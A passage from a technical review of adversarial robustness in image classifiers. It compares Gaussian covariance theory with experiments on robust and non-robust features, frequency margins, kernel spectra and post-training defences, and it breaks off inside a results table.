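The main experiment has 30 robust features with values of up to 6 and 70 non-robust ones with values of up to 0.2. Each feature appears in 10% to 22% of inputs, depending on the sparsity setting. Half of the adversarial training loss comes from clean inputs and half from ℓ2-attacked inputs. At all four sparsity settings, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features, meaning their directions shrank to a length below 0.01. At the two sparsest settings, the standard model dropped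 none.

The planted non-robust features are easy to remove. The budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 to 1.4 in this data, which is several times the largest value of any non-robust feature. All 70 non-robust features together contribute only about 0.3% of the squared signal, so the model loses little by dropping them. The experiment therefore shows removal for features that are both weak and unimportant to the loss. By contrast, the quiet coordinate in the two-Gaussian example is fragile but highly informative.

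The evidence that interference causes the removal is weaker. Kept features had an average interference near −1, and dropped ones had higher values. But Elimadi measured this after training, when the vectors for dropped features had almost no length, and scaling such short vectors to length 1 can magnify arbitrary remnants. In an earlier experiment without planted features, the adversarial model also dropped more features than the standard one at every sparsity setting, but Elimadi had chosen the range of settings because the difference was consistent within it.

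## Tests of the Gaussian predictions on image data

Researchers can test several predictions of the Gaussian models without looking inside a network. The most robust rule against an ℓ2 adversary multiplies the standard weight on a principal direction of variance σ² by σ²/(σ² + τ). A robust classifier should therefore make little use of low-variance directions, even when they help predict the label.

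Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so most of the variance in photographs lies at low *spatial frequencies*, which correspond to broad areas of light and shade. The low-variance directions should therefore mostly be high frequencies, which correspond to fine texture. The models also predict that the gradient of a robust classifier's score points more directly from one class to the other than a standard classifier's does, as Theorem 3 states for two Gaussians.

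Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used convolutional networks on small photographs. A few papers from 2026 repeat or extend parts of them.

### A training set rebuilt from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues asked whether standard training produces a robust network when only robust features in the data predict the label. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1. They used the activations of its next-to-last layer as the robust features.

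For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activations nearly matched those of x. The altered image then received the label of x. Since the starting image was random, anything in it that the robust network ignored should carry no information about the label. As a control, they built a second data set in the same way from a standard network's activations. They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on ordinary photographs:

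| Training data | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust data set produced substantial robustness, and the control shows that rebuilding the images alone does not. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the 48.2% accuracy under attack by at most two percentage points.

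The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.3% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.5% on new rebuilt images and 48.3% on ordinary test images. Part of the gap therefore comes from poor generalisation and part from differences between rebuilt and ordinary images.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), a replication on CIFAR-10, confirmed that training on the robust data set gives some robustness, but found a much larger gap from adversarial training under a stronger attack. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy and the network trained on the robust data set had 2.0%. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about seven times the 0.25 in the original test.

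### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets that look mislabelled. They assigned each image a new label t and used a standard network to find a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made the network classify the image as t. In one version t was random, and in the other it was the next class in the list, so every photograph of a frog had the label "horse".

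They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% with random training labels and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad animal classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help classify unaltered photographs.

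The training set with shifted labels is the harder test because all its robust features are paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would label a frog as a horse. The trained network gave this shifted answer on only 16.2% of test images and the correct answer on 43.7%. When a robust network supplied the perturbations instead, the trained network gave the shifted answer on 65.5% of test images and the correct answer on 5.8%.

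Robust features can explain part of the result with random labels. A perturbation towards "cat" can slightly strengthen a robust cat feature, and the images' original robust features don't outweigh this effect because they are uncorrelated with the random labels. Goh (2019) measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features from a robust linear model. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. With shifted labels it reached 6.8%, which is below chance and so shows no sign of leakage.

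Goh compares the 23.5% accuracy with a total of 88%, but the tests used CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%. The 88% appears to come from the Restricted ImageNet result. On CIFAR-10, the robust features recover about a quarter of the gain over the 10% expected from guessing. This is a lower bound because robust nonlinear features might recover more.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They agreed that leakage can occur with random labels and said they had designed the shifted labels partly to exclude it. They also clarified that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and new networks could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Some adversarial examples thus exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns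 in the data.

Another objection, from Eric Wallace, was that the new network merely copies the old one, because the old one's errors determine which perturbation goes with which label. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights and must be learning the same features, as they had claimed.

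Later work supports the existence of useful non-robust features, but how useful they are is less clear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports lower accuracies for the same construction on CIFAR-10, 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with shifted labels. The replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also found that a network trained on either relabelled set learns to classify ordinary images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the experiment to five medical image collections and finds useful non-robust features there too.

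*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are not really useful because their usefulness in supervised training does not carry over to other kinds of training, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of images. If this is right, the features are real patterns in the data, but mainly supervised classifiers benefit from them.

### What the data-set experiments say about covariance

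None of these experiments measured a variance. Running them on two Gaussians, where we can calculate the outcome, shows how little they reveal about covariance.

A linear classifier with weights w can be treated as having a single feature, its score wᵀx. To rebuild an input x, gradient descent starts from a random input x₀ and moves it along w until its score equals that of x. The rebuilt input matches x along w and matches x₀ in every perpendicular direction. Since x₀ is unrelated to the label, only the score is informative, so standard training on the rebuilt data recovers w up to a scale factor.

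In the two-feature example (means 1 and 0.3, variances 1 and 0.01), the robust Bayes weights for a budget of 0.5 are (0.60, 0.44). Standard training on the rebuilt data would return these weights, which have 72.5% robust accuracy, while standard training on the original data gives 5.7%. But the argument works for any w, so the experiment succeeds whenever the first classifier is robust, whether or not its robustness comes from covariance.

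Training on shifted labels also works in the example. With two classes, shifting means swapping the labels. The attack moves each input by 0.5 towards its new label, almost entirely along the quiet coordinate. For inputs with the new label +1, the mean of the quiet coordinate rises from −0.3 to about 0.2, while the mean of the loud coordinate stays near −0.98. Standard training then gives weights of about (−0.98, 20). The weight on the loud coordinate has the wrong sign, but the classifier is still right on 98.8% of the original data.

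A model whose fragile features do not have low variance gives a similar result. In the earlier example based on the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the one strong, robust feature has a within-class variance of 0.19, while each of the 10,000 weak, fragile features has a variance of 1. A linear classifier trained on inputs attacked with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 and given swapped labels would still classify more than 90% of the original data correctly. The relabelling experiments therefore show that fragile, predictive features exist, but not that they have low variance.

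*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* takes networks trained on relabelled images, which should rely on non-robust features, and tests them on images rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features should be useful. With random labels, accuracy was 21% to 23% on images rebuilt from networks with budgets between 1/16 and 1. With shifted labels, which control for leakage, it was 11% to 14%, only slightly above chance. The paper concludes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers.

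The two-Gaussian model suggests a simpler explanation. The robust weights (0.60, 0.44) include the quiet coordinate, so rebuilding an input changes that coordinate too. A classifier that used only the quiet coordinate would then do well above chance on the rebuilt data, even though the two coordinates vary independently within each class.

### The principal directions of trucks and frogs

Goh examined variance directly, using the CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. The earlier formula for linear features implies that an ℓ2 attack lowers a principal direction's correlation with the label by ε/λ, where λ is the direction's standard deviation, so directions with a smaller λ lose more.

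The less robust and less useful directions in Goh's plot were the high-frequency ones, which supports the link between low variance and high frequency.

A feature that was both fragile and highly predictive appeared only when Goh combined many directions. If k uncorrelated directions all have standard deviation λ and a correlation of magnitude ρ with the label, and each is added with the sign that matches its correlation, their sum has correlation √k·ρ, while its loss under attack stays at ε/λ. For example, a hundred directions with a correlation of only 0.05 each combine into one feature that has a correlation of 0.5 and is as fragile as each direction alone.

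This fits the Gaussian theory, in which a direction that is weakly correlated with the label can still receive a large weight if its variance is small enough. However, the plot covers only linear features for one pair of classes and does not show which of these directions a trained network uses.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the experiment with shifted labels to answer Goh's objection that a useful feature can count as non-robust merely because a fragile, useless one contaminates it. If networks relied on contaminated features, the attack would reverse only the useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label. A new network trained on those images would then do badly on ordinary photographs, but the networks in the experiment did much better than chance. This argument concerns the features that the networks used and does not repair the definition of a non-robust feature.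 Goh describes finding a better definition as an open problem.

### Margins at different spatial frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how sensitive networks are to each frequency band. They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of cosine waves. These waves are close to the principal directions of natural images, so a frequency band roughly corresponds to a range of variances. For each band, they searched for the shortest perturbation within the band that changes the network's prediction. The length of this perturbation is the *margin* in that band, so a large margin means that the network is insensitive to changes in the band.

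In the two-feature example, the standard weights give an input at the class mean a margin of 10 along the loud coordinate and 0.33 along the quiet one. The robust Bayes weights for a budget of 0.5 give margins of about 1.2 and 1.7. The Gaussian model thus predicts that adversarial training raises margins most in quiet, high-frequency directions.

As predicted, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had larger margins than standard ones, and that the increase was greatest at high frequencies on all three data sets they tested (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet).

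The standard networks fit the example less well. On MNIST and ImageNet, their margins were already large at high frequencies and small at low ones, the reverse of the example. This is consistent with the general formula, in which the standard weight is μᵢ/σᵢ², because even the standard classifier gives high frequencies little weight if the difference between the classes shrinks faster than the variance as frequency rises. But the result means that we cannot tell where a standard network is vulnerable from low variance alone.

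CIFAR-10 is closer to the example, with margins spread fairly evenly across frequencies. To test whether its high frequencies matter, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed them, keeping only the 16 × 16 lowest-frequency components of each 32 × 32 image. A network trained on the filtered images was insensitive to high frequencies and lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. But a network trained on ordinary images classified only 27.5% of the filtered ones correctly. Standard training therefore made the network depend on high frequencies that were largely unnecessary for accuracy.

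They also swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, so the pattern depends on the data, not only on the architecture.

Networks can also learn to classify images from their high-frequency components alone, as Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in the discussion of the original paper. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this as another case of a network learning from data that look meaningless to people.

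Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations used in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 contained mostly low frequencies, although the margins grew most at high ones. They explain this with a synthetic data set whose classes a network can separate either by a simple boundary along one direction or by a complicated, alternating pattern along another. When they slightly increased the separation between the classes along the first direction, the network abruptly stopped using the second. On this account, adversarial training makes a network stop using some features by moving the training images slightly in other directions.

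A linear classifier shows the same mismatch without an abrupt switch. The worst ℓ2 attack points along the classifier's current weights. If the weights start at zero, the first training step moves them along μ = (1, 0.3), and the robust solution is (0.60, 0.44), so the loud coordinate has the larger weight both after the first step and in the solution. The attack therefore perturbs the loud coordinate more, but the biggest difference from standard training is in the quiet coordinate, whose weight would grow to 30 times the loud one's under standard training. Low-frequency perturbations with high-frequency effects are thus compatible with the Gaussian explanation, but they do not rule out others.

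Two other results do not fit any linear model. For a linear classifier whose weights have the same signs as the class means, if each component of μ is divided by the margin in its direction, the results add up to exactly 1. (In the example, 1/10 + 0.3/0.33 ≈ 1.) Retraining such a classifier therefore cannot raise all of these margins together. In the example, the margin in the loud direction falls from 10 to 1.2, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the margins of adversarially trained networks as higher in general. They also continued training a standard network after perturbing only 100 of its training images. The margins around those images grew sharply, while the margins around 1,000 unmodified images changed much less. A linear classifier cannot make such a local change because it has one boundary for all inputs.

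A preference for low frequencies does not guarantee robustness. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compares neurally guided networks, whose training uses measurements of brain activity, with networks deliberately biased towards low frequencies. The biased networks shifted much further towards low frequencies than the guided networks but gained only modest robustness, so the shift cannot by itself explain the guided networks' advantage. These networks were not adversarially trained, but the result still weakens any argument that infers the cause of robustness from a change in frequency alone.

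### The covariance of adversarial perturbations

Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, attacked every test image and computed the covariance of the perturbations across pixels. Correlations faded much faster with distance in the perturbations than in the photographs, where even fairly distant pixels are correlated. Projected gradient descent and a single-step version of it gave almost identical covariance matrices.

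Roth and colleagues infer that a vulnerable network gives too much weight to short-range patterns and too little to long-range ones. This agrees with the Gaussian theory, in which the attack points along Σ\*⁻¹μ and so emphasises directions where the images vary little. Because the perturbations have short-range correlations, they contain a larger share of high frequencies than the photographs do.

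The comparison is only suggestive, because unstructured noise would have short-range correlations too. A better test would compare perturbations of standard and adversarially trained networks with the same architecture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw low-frequency perturbations during adversarial training, which is consistent with the prediction, but they used a different network and measurement.

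Roth and colleagues also used the perturbation covariance, Σ_ξ, to train more robust networks. They added the penalty

½ gᵀΣ_ξ g

to the loss, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the image. The penalty approximates training on images with added noise of covariance Σ_ξ. For two Gaussians, such noise would change the best weights to (Σ\* + Σ_ξ)⁻¹μ, so it generalises the τI of the robust Bayes rule to unequal amounts of added variance. Against perturbations with long-range correlations, the method was over 25% more accurate than versions that ignore the covariance structure. This supports adding variance in the directions an attacker uses, but it does not show that ordinary adversarial training works in the same way.

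### Training with very large perturbations

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) describes a result that holds for Gaussian data but fails on photographs. Hayes trained linear classifiers on two Gaussians with equal variances and an ℓ∞ budget larger than the class means. The classifiers became accurate on clean data even though the adversary could move the average input of each class past the centre of the other, which made the training data look mislabelled.

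With a loss of −y·θᵀx, where θ is the list of weights, the average training step for one weight θⱼ with mean μⱼ > 0 is

η(μⱼ − ε) if θⱼ is positive, and η(μⱼ + ε) if it is negative,

where η is the step size. When ε is larger than μⱼ, a positive weight shrinks and a negative one grows, so the weight keeps crossing zero. But the upward steps are larger than the downward ones, so the weight spends more time above zero than below it. Since it stays near zero, its average step over a long run must be zero, and the share of time above zero is therefore

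½(1 + μⱼ/ε).

For ε = 1.5μⱼ the share is 5/6, which matches a worked example by Hayes. For ε = 20μⱼ it is 52.5%.

In one dimension, any positive weight gives the best possible clean accuracy. In higher dimensions, the relative sizes of the weights also matter, contrary to Hayes's claim that any set of all-positive weights is optimal. With two coordinates of mean 1 and variance 1, weights of (1, 0.01) give 84% accuracy, while equal weights give 92%. The experiments do not depend on Hayes's claim. With 100 coordinates of mean 1, test accuracy reached 100% for budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4. At a budget of 10, it averaged 80% to 90% with two of the loss functions and fluctuated between 0% and 100% with a third.

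Hayes then adversarially trained ResNet-18, a smaller image network, on CIFAR-10. With ℓ∞ budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, the network's clean accuracy never rose above 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

Hayes says little about why the two cases differ, but the theory of the robust Bayes classifier may explain the difference. When an ℓ∞ budget exceeds every class mean, the best weights are all zero, so the linear classifier has no robust rule to learn. Its accuracy comes from small fluctuations in its weights around zero that happen to favour the correct sign. Its label depends only on the sign of its score, so even tiny weights can give perfect clean accuracy.

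For CIFAR-10, an adversary with a budget of 127/255 can turn every photograph almost uniformly grey, so again no classifier can do better than guessing under attack. A deep network does best by giving every image the same scores. Small fluctuations around that solution then determine how the network ranks the ten classes, but they pass through many layers and have no bias towards the correct ranking comparable to the positive bias in each linear weight.

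The property that failed to transfer therefore belongs to the training steps at perturbation budgets where robust classification is impossible. Hayes' Gaussian data had equal variances in all directions, so the failure is not evidence against the predictions about covariance. It does show that comparing a Gaussian model with a network by clean accuracy after adversarial training can be misleading.

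### Gradients and class differences

There is less evidence on gradient alignment. People find the gradients of robust image networks more meaningful than those of standard networks, but their judgements do not measure the angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means, which is the angle in Theorem 3.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) came closer to testing that angle. They trained classifiers on two Gaussians in two dimensions and found that the boundaries of robust models tended to align better with the difference between the means. Ilyas and colleagues call this a special case of their theory and say the exact statement fails in higher dimensions. Their own robust fit doesn't need that caution because, as shown earlier, it never worsens the alignment for any μ. The same holds for the robust Bayes weights, since adding τ to every variance also brings the ratios between the variances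 closer to 1. But Kim, Seo and Jeon's experiment used the kind of data for which the theorem was proved, so it provides little evidence about photographs.

The frequency margins provide indirect evidence. Where a network is roughly linear around an image, a larger margin in a frequency band means that the gradient is smaller in that band, relative to the gap between the two classes' scores. The large increase in margin at high frequencies therefore suggests that the gradients of adversarially trained networks contain relatively less fine texture. These gradients would then align better with the difference between the two class averages if that difference is mostly at low frequencies, as expected when averaging thousands of photographs whose subjects are in different positions.

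A direct test would measure the angle between each image's gradient and the difference between the two class averages, in standard and adversarially trained networks. Poor alignment could be hard to interpret, however, because a deep network's gradient changes from image to image while the difference between the averages is fixed. For example, a network that responds correctly to a frog's outline wherever it appears could have a gradient that follows the outline but aligns poorly with that difference.

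## Covariance spectra inside trained deep networks

The Gaussian theory describes a covariance that a model fits, but researchers can measure a deep network's activations. Relating the two requires an assumption about what the hidden layers do. Under the simplest assumption, the effect reverses, so a more even fitted covariance corresponds to less even activations.

### From fitted covariance to activation variance

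Suppose a hidden layer divides each coordinate by the standard deviation that the model has fitted for it. If the true standard deviation is σ\* and the fitted one is σ_r, the activation has a variance within each class of

σ\*² / σ_r².

The standard model fits the true variances, so all its activation variances are 1. Robust maximum likelihood inflates the variances of low-variance directions by the largest factor, so those directions have the smallest activation variances after the division. In the two-feature example with a budget of 0.5, the fitted variances are 1.46 and 0.31, and the activation variances are about 0.68 and 0.03. The condition number κ of the fitted covariance is 4.75, down from 100 in the standard model, but κ for the activations is about 21, up from 1. With the robust Bayes covariance Σ\* + τI, the activation variances would be about 0.60 and 0.014, and their κ would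 be about 41.

Real networks need not rescale their inputs this way, and networks that make the same decisions can have different activation covariances. For example, a robust Bayes classifier that divides its inputs by their true standard deviations and does all the damping in its last step, with weights of (0.60, 0.044), has a perfectly flat activation spectrum. A flat spectrum in a robust network would therefore not refute the theory, though a steep one would fit it.

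The spectrum also depends on which inputs are used. The derivation concerns variance within a class, but researchers usually compute activation covariance over all classes together, which adds the spread between the class means. In the example, this pooled covariance has a κ of 11 for the standard model and 9.6 for the robust one, so the predicted steepening disappears. This happens because the division also moves the class means, which in the quiet coordinate lie at ±3 in the standard model and at only ±0.54 in the robust one.

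### Activation spectra of standard and robust ResNets

In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) measured activations at 16 stages of a standard ResNet-50 and of one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They wanted to explain why some networks predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex better than others, so their experiment does not test robustness.

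They used existing recordings of neural responses to 135 textures for the early visual areas V1 and V2, and to 3,200 images of objects for the later areas V4 and IT. For each stage, they fitted a ridge regression from the activations to the neural responses on 60% of the images and tested it on the rest.

Each principal component of the activations has an eigenvalue λᵢ and a pattern of high and low values across the images. Let Wᵢ be the share of the neural responses' variation that follows pattern i. With p training images, the prediction error is approximately the sum over all components of Wᵢ times a factor proportional to

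1 / (pλᵢ + k)²,

where k is the same for every component. The regression therefore learns the patterns with large eigenvalues fastest, and it does best when the neurons follow those patterns.

Canatar and colleagues used this formula to calculate the error of hybrids that combine one network's eigenvalues with the other's Wᵢ. For V1, the robust network's Wᵢ gave lower errors with either set of eigenvalues. The choice of eigenvalues hardly mattered in the first eight stages and mattered somewhat in the last eight. For V2, V4 and IT, the two networks predicted the neurons about equally well, although the robust network's errors were concentrated in fewer components.

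Adversarial training thus changed more than the eigenvalues, whereas the Gaussian fit keeps the principal directions and changes only their variances. The swap cannot show whether this apparent contradiction is real, because the hybrid matches eigenvalues to patterns by rank. If a network only rescaled a set of uncorrelated features, the patterns across images would stay the same, but their ranking by eigenvalue could change, which would look like a change in the patterns.

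Canatar and colleagues also plot the eigenvalues of both networks at every stage, but they draw no conclusion about which spectrum is steeper. Their other results suggest that the answer could depend on the images. In a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against an ℓ∞ attack, the eigenvalues of early stages fell more slowly than those of late stages when the inputs were textures, but faster when the inputs were images of objects.

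The number of images is also a limit. A stage can have around a million activations, but 135 images give at most 135 nonzero eigenvalues. The texture data therefore cannot be used to measure the directions with the least variance, where the Gaussian theory predicts the greatest difference.

Two studies of the same network could also disagree about its spectrum because only one averages activations over positions. Canatar and colleagues computed an *effective dimension*, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals the number of directions when all eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. Across their networks, it did not correlate strongly with the error in predicting neurons' responses. When they first averaged each convolutional filter's activations over the image, a fairly strong relationship appeared for IT.

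The standard ResNet also classifies more ImageNet validation images correctly than the robust one (80.6% versus 56.3%), and the two networks' weights come from different software libraries, so their training may have differed in more than robustness. A better comparison would include a standard network with accuracy as low as the robust one's. Steep spectra are not specific to robust training, since Canatar and colleagues found that the spectrum of an untrained ResNet-50 fell much faster than that of a trained one.

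### Robust features in the tangent kernel

Results on the tangent kernel are clearer, but the kernel differs from the activation covariance. The kernel Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights, evaluated at inputs x and x′. It is large when a training step on one input also changes the output for the other. For n training inputs, these values form an n × n matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ.

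If a network is wide enough and its learning rate low enough, the kernel barely changes during training, and the network's final prediction is a sum of n terms:

fᵢ(x) = Θ(x, X) vᵢ (vᵢᵀY) / λᵢ,

where X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, treat each term as a feature and measure how accurately it classifies on its own, with and without an attack.

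A linear model shows how this relates to covariance. The gradient of wᵀx with respect to w is x, so the kernel is xᵀx′ and each fᵢ is a multiple of the input's projection onto one principal direction of the data. An ℓ2 attack weakens the features with the largest eigenvalues least because those projections have the highest variance, as with Goh's principal directions of trucks and frogs.

Tsilivis and Kempe also found that, in the kernels of nonlinear networks, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many others were accurate on clean images but failed under attack. They examined the first 100 features for MNIST digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 cars and aeroplanes, with a budget of 8/255. The pattern held for several fully connected and convolutional architectures.

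However, the attack used was a weak one, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It changes every pixel by the full budget in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the worst perturbation for a linear feature but can miss it for a nonlinear one, so some features that seem robust may not be. A stronger attack could weaken the pattern if the top features are more nonlinear than the rest.

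The analysis carries over to some real networks. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units at a low learning rate, then attacked them with perturbations computed from the kernel alone. These lowered accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from the networks' own gradients, eventually to 0%.

Gradient descent learns features with large eigenvalues fastest, so standard training picks up robust features early and fragile ones later. Keeping only the robust features might therefore be a simple defence. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their accuracy under attack and built new kernels from the most robust ones. These kernels gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, but on the ten digits, no number of features gave both useful accuracy and robustness.

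The paper concludes that a standard model's robust features are probably not enough. But the experiment tested only one way of using them, which was to keep each feature at its original eigenvalue or remove it. The robust Gaussian rule instead reduces the weight of quiet directions gradually, which works better in the two-feature example than dropping the quiet coordinate.

### How the kernel changes during adversarial training

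In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked this change for 200 epochs in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, comparing standard training with adversarial training against a 20-step attack of size 8/255. They measured the kernel's rotation as one minus the cosine between two kernel matrices, a measure that ignores the matrices' overall scale.

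The adversarial kernel rotated further than the standard one but settled after a few epochs. The standard kernel kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe also computed

(λ₁² + … + λ₂₀²) / (the sum of λᵢ² over all eigenvalues),

the share of the squared spectrum that belongs to the top 20 eigenvalues. This share was much larger after adversarial training, so the robust network had the steeper kernel spectrum.

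The rescaling argument predicts steepening for activations, but the agreement is loose because the kernel combines the gradients of every layer's weights, and the share is for a single batch of images with all classes pooled. The inputs also differed between the two kernels, because Tsilivis and Kempe evaluate the kernel on the attacked images during adversarial training. Computing both kernels on the same clean images would show how much of the difference comes from the networks.

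When Tsilivis and Kempe trained on MNIST against the one-step FGSM attack, the share in the top eigenvalues fell below its level under standard training. They suspect *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network learns to withstand the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. If so, the concentration of the spectrum depends on adversarial training making the network robust, not just on perturbing the training images.

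The leading features also changed. Within the space of the top 20 eigenvalues, the kernel rotated substantially during adversarial training and less during standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe infer that adversarial training changes the robust features as well as giving them more weight. The Gaussian theory does not include this effect because its directions are fixed. The patch model of Li and Li is closer, since a network trained under attack in that model learns features that standard training neglects.

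They also froze the kernel partway through adversarial training and continued with the resulting linear model. Its performance largely stagnated, and freezing the kernel earlier left a wider gap between clean and robust accuracy. The changes to the kernel seem to contribute to robustness, although freezing it also makes the model less flexible in general.

### Imposing a spectrum on a network

Comparing trained networks cannot show whether the spectrum causes robustness, so Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) changed the spectrum directly in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. They took their target spectrum from the visual cortex of mice, where Stringer and colleagues (2019) had recorded about 10,000 neurons and found that the nth eigenvalue of the neurons' covariance was roughly proportional to 1/n. Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the eigenvalues of a very large population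 fall too slowly, its response cannot be a smooth function of the image, so a small change to the image could cause a large change in the response.

Nassar and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. It compares each eigenvalue λₙ of a layer's activation covariance with a target γₙ proportional to 1/n:

(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1).

The squared term penalises any deviation from the target, and the other term adds a further penalty when an eigenvalue is above it. The penalty starts at the tenth eigenvalue, so the largest nine are unpenalised. The tenth eigenvalue also sets the scale of the target. The networks trained only on clean MNIST images. The attacks were FGSM and 40-step projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ bound.

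In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty made the classifier significantly more robust to both attacks, though far less robust than the best defences of the time. The penalised network's spectrum was flatter than the ordinary network's, so many more directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance.

In this experiment, flattening the spectrum increased robustness, whereas in the rescaling argument the robust model has the steeper spectrum. The two results start from different spectra. The standard Gaussian model has a perfectly flat activation spectrum, and robustness steepens it. The ordinary MNIST network's spectrum was already steeper than 1/n, and the penalty flattened it towards the target.

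Nassar and colleagues also tested a perfectly flat spectrum. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, they *whitened* the second layer, transforming its activations to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. This made the network less robust. The two-feature example suggests why. Whitening its inputs multiplies the quiet coordinate by 10, so a perturbation of 0.5 becomes one of 5. Later layers could undo this amplification, but standard training does not optimize for that.

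A 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer is not sufficient for robustness. In the three-layer network, using the penalty to impose this spectrum on only the last hidden layer had no effect on robustness and did not repair the damage from whitening the layer before it. Penalising all three layers helped. In a small convolutional network, penalising the last hidden layer was enough, and penalising the other layers as well added little.

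Networks can also be robust without a 1/n spectrum. For comparison, Nassar and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which directly discourages sensitivity to small changes. These networks were more robust to both attacks than the ones with the spectral penalty, though their spectra did not follow 1/n. The spectral penalty may therefore work by reducing this sensitivity, and the exact shape of the spectrum may be incidental.

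The size of the gains is uncertain. Each result comes from three training runs, and the main comparisons show the best of three penalty strengths. Both attacks also follow the network's gradient, so they could fail because the penalty made the gradient uninformative, even if the classifier is not robust. Testing with an attack that uses no gradients would help rule this out.

### Discarding directions after training

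Another intervention leaves the hidden layers alone. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, take a trained network and compute the eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of its next-to-last layer's activation covariance, without subtracting the mean. With β_c for the last layer's weights for class c, they give each eigenvector the score

λᵢ (β_cᵀuᵢ)².

The defence keeps the K eigenvectors with the highest scores for each class and projects the last layer's weights onto their span. K is usually the number of classes. The defence requires no further training and does not slow the network down.

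A theorem motivates the score with a lower bound on how well a class score still correlates with the label under attack. The bound is the correlation on clean inputs minus a penalty for the attack. The penalty uses a single constant, the most that the hidden layers can stretch any perturbation, so it is the same for every choice of eigenvectors. Maximising the bound therefore selects the directions that contribute most to the class score on clean data, regardless of how easily an attack can move them.

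The two-feature example shows that the defence can work or fail depending on how the network represents its inputs. Suppose the hidden layer passes the inputs through unchanged and the last step applies the standard weights (1, 30). The eigenvector with the highest score is about (0.99, 0.15), and keeping only that eigenvector raises robust accuracy from 5.7% to 70.5%. Now suppose the hidden layer whitens the inputs within each class and the last step applies weights of (1, 3), so that every input gets the same label as before. The last step's weights then lie exactly along the top eigenvector, so the projection changes nothing.

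Singh and colleagues tested the projection on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks were projected gradient descent with 40 steps for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and they targeted the network with its projection in place. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of predictions under attack. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the projection:

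| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% | 0.4% → 9.7% |
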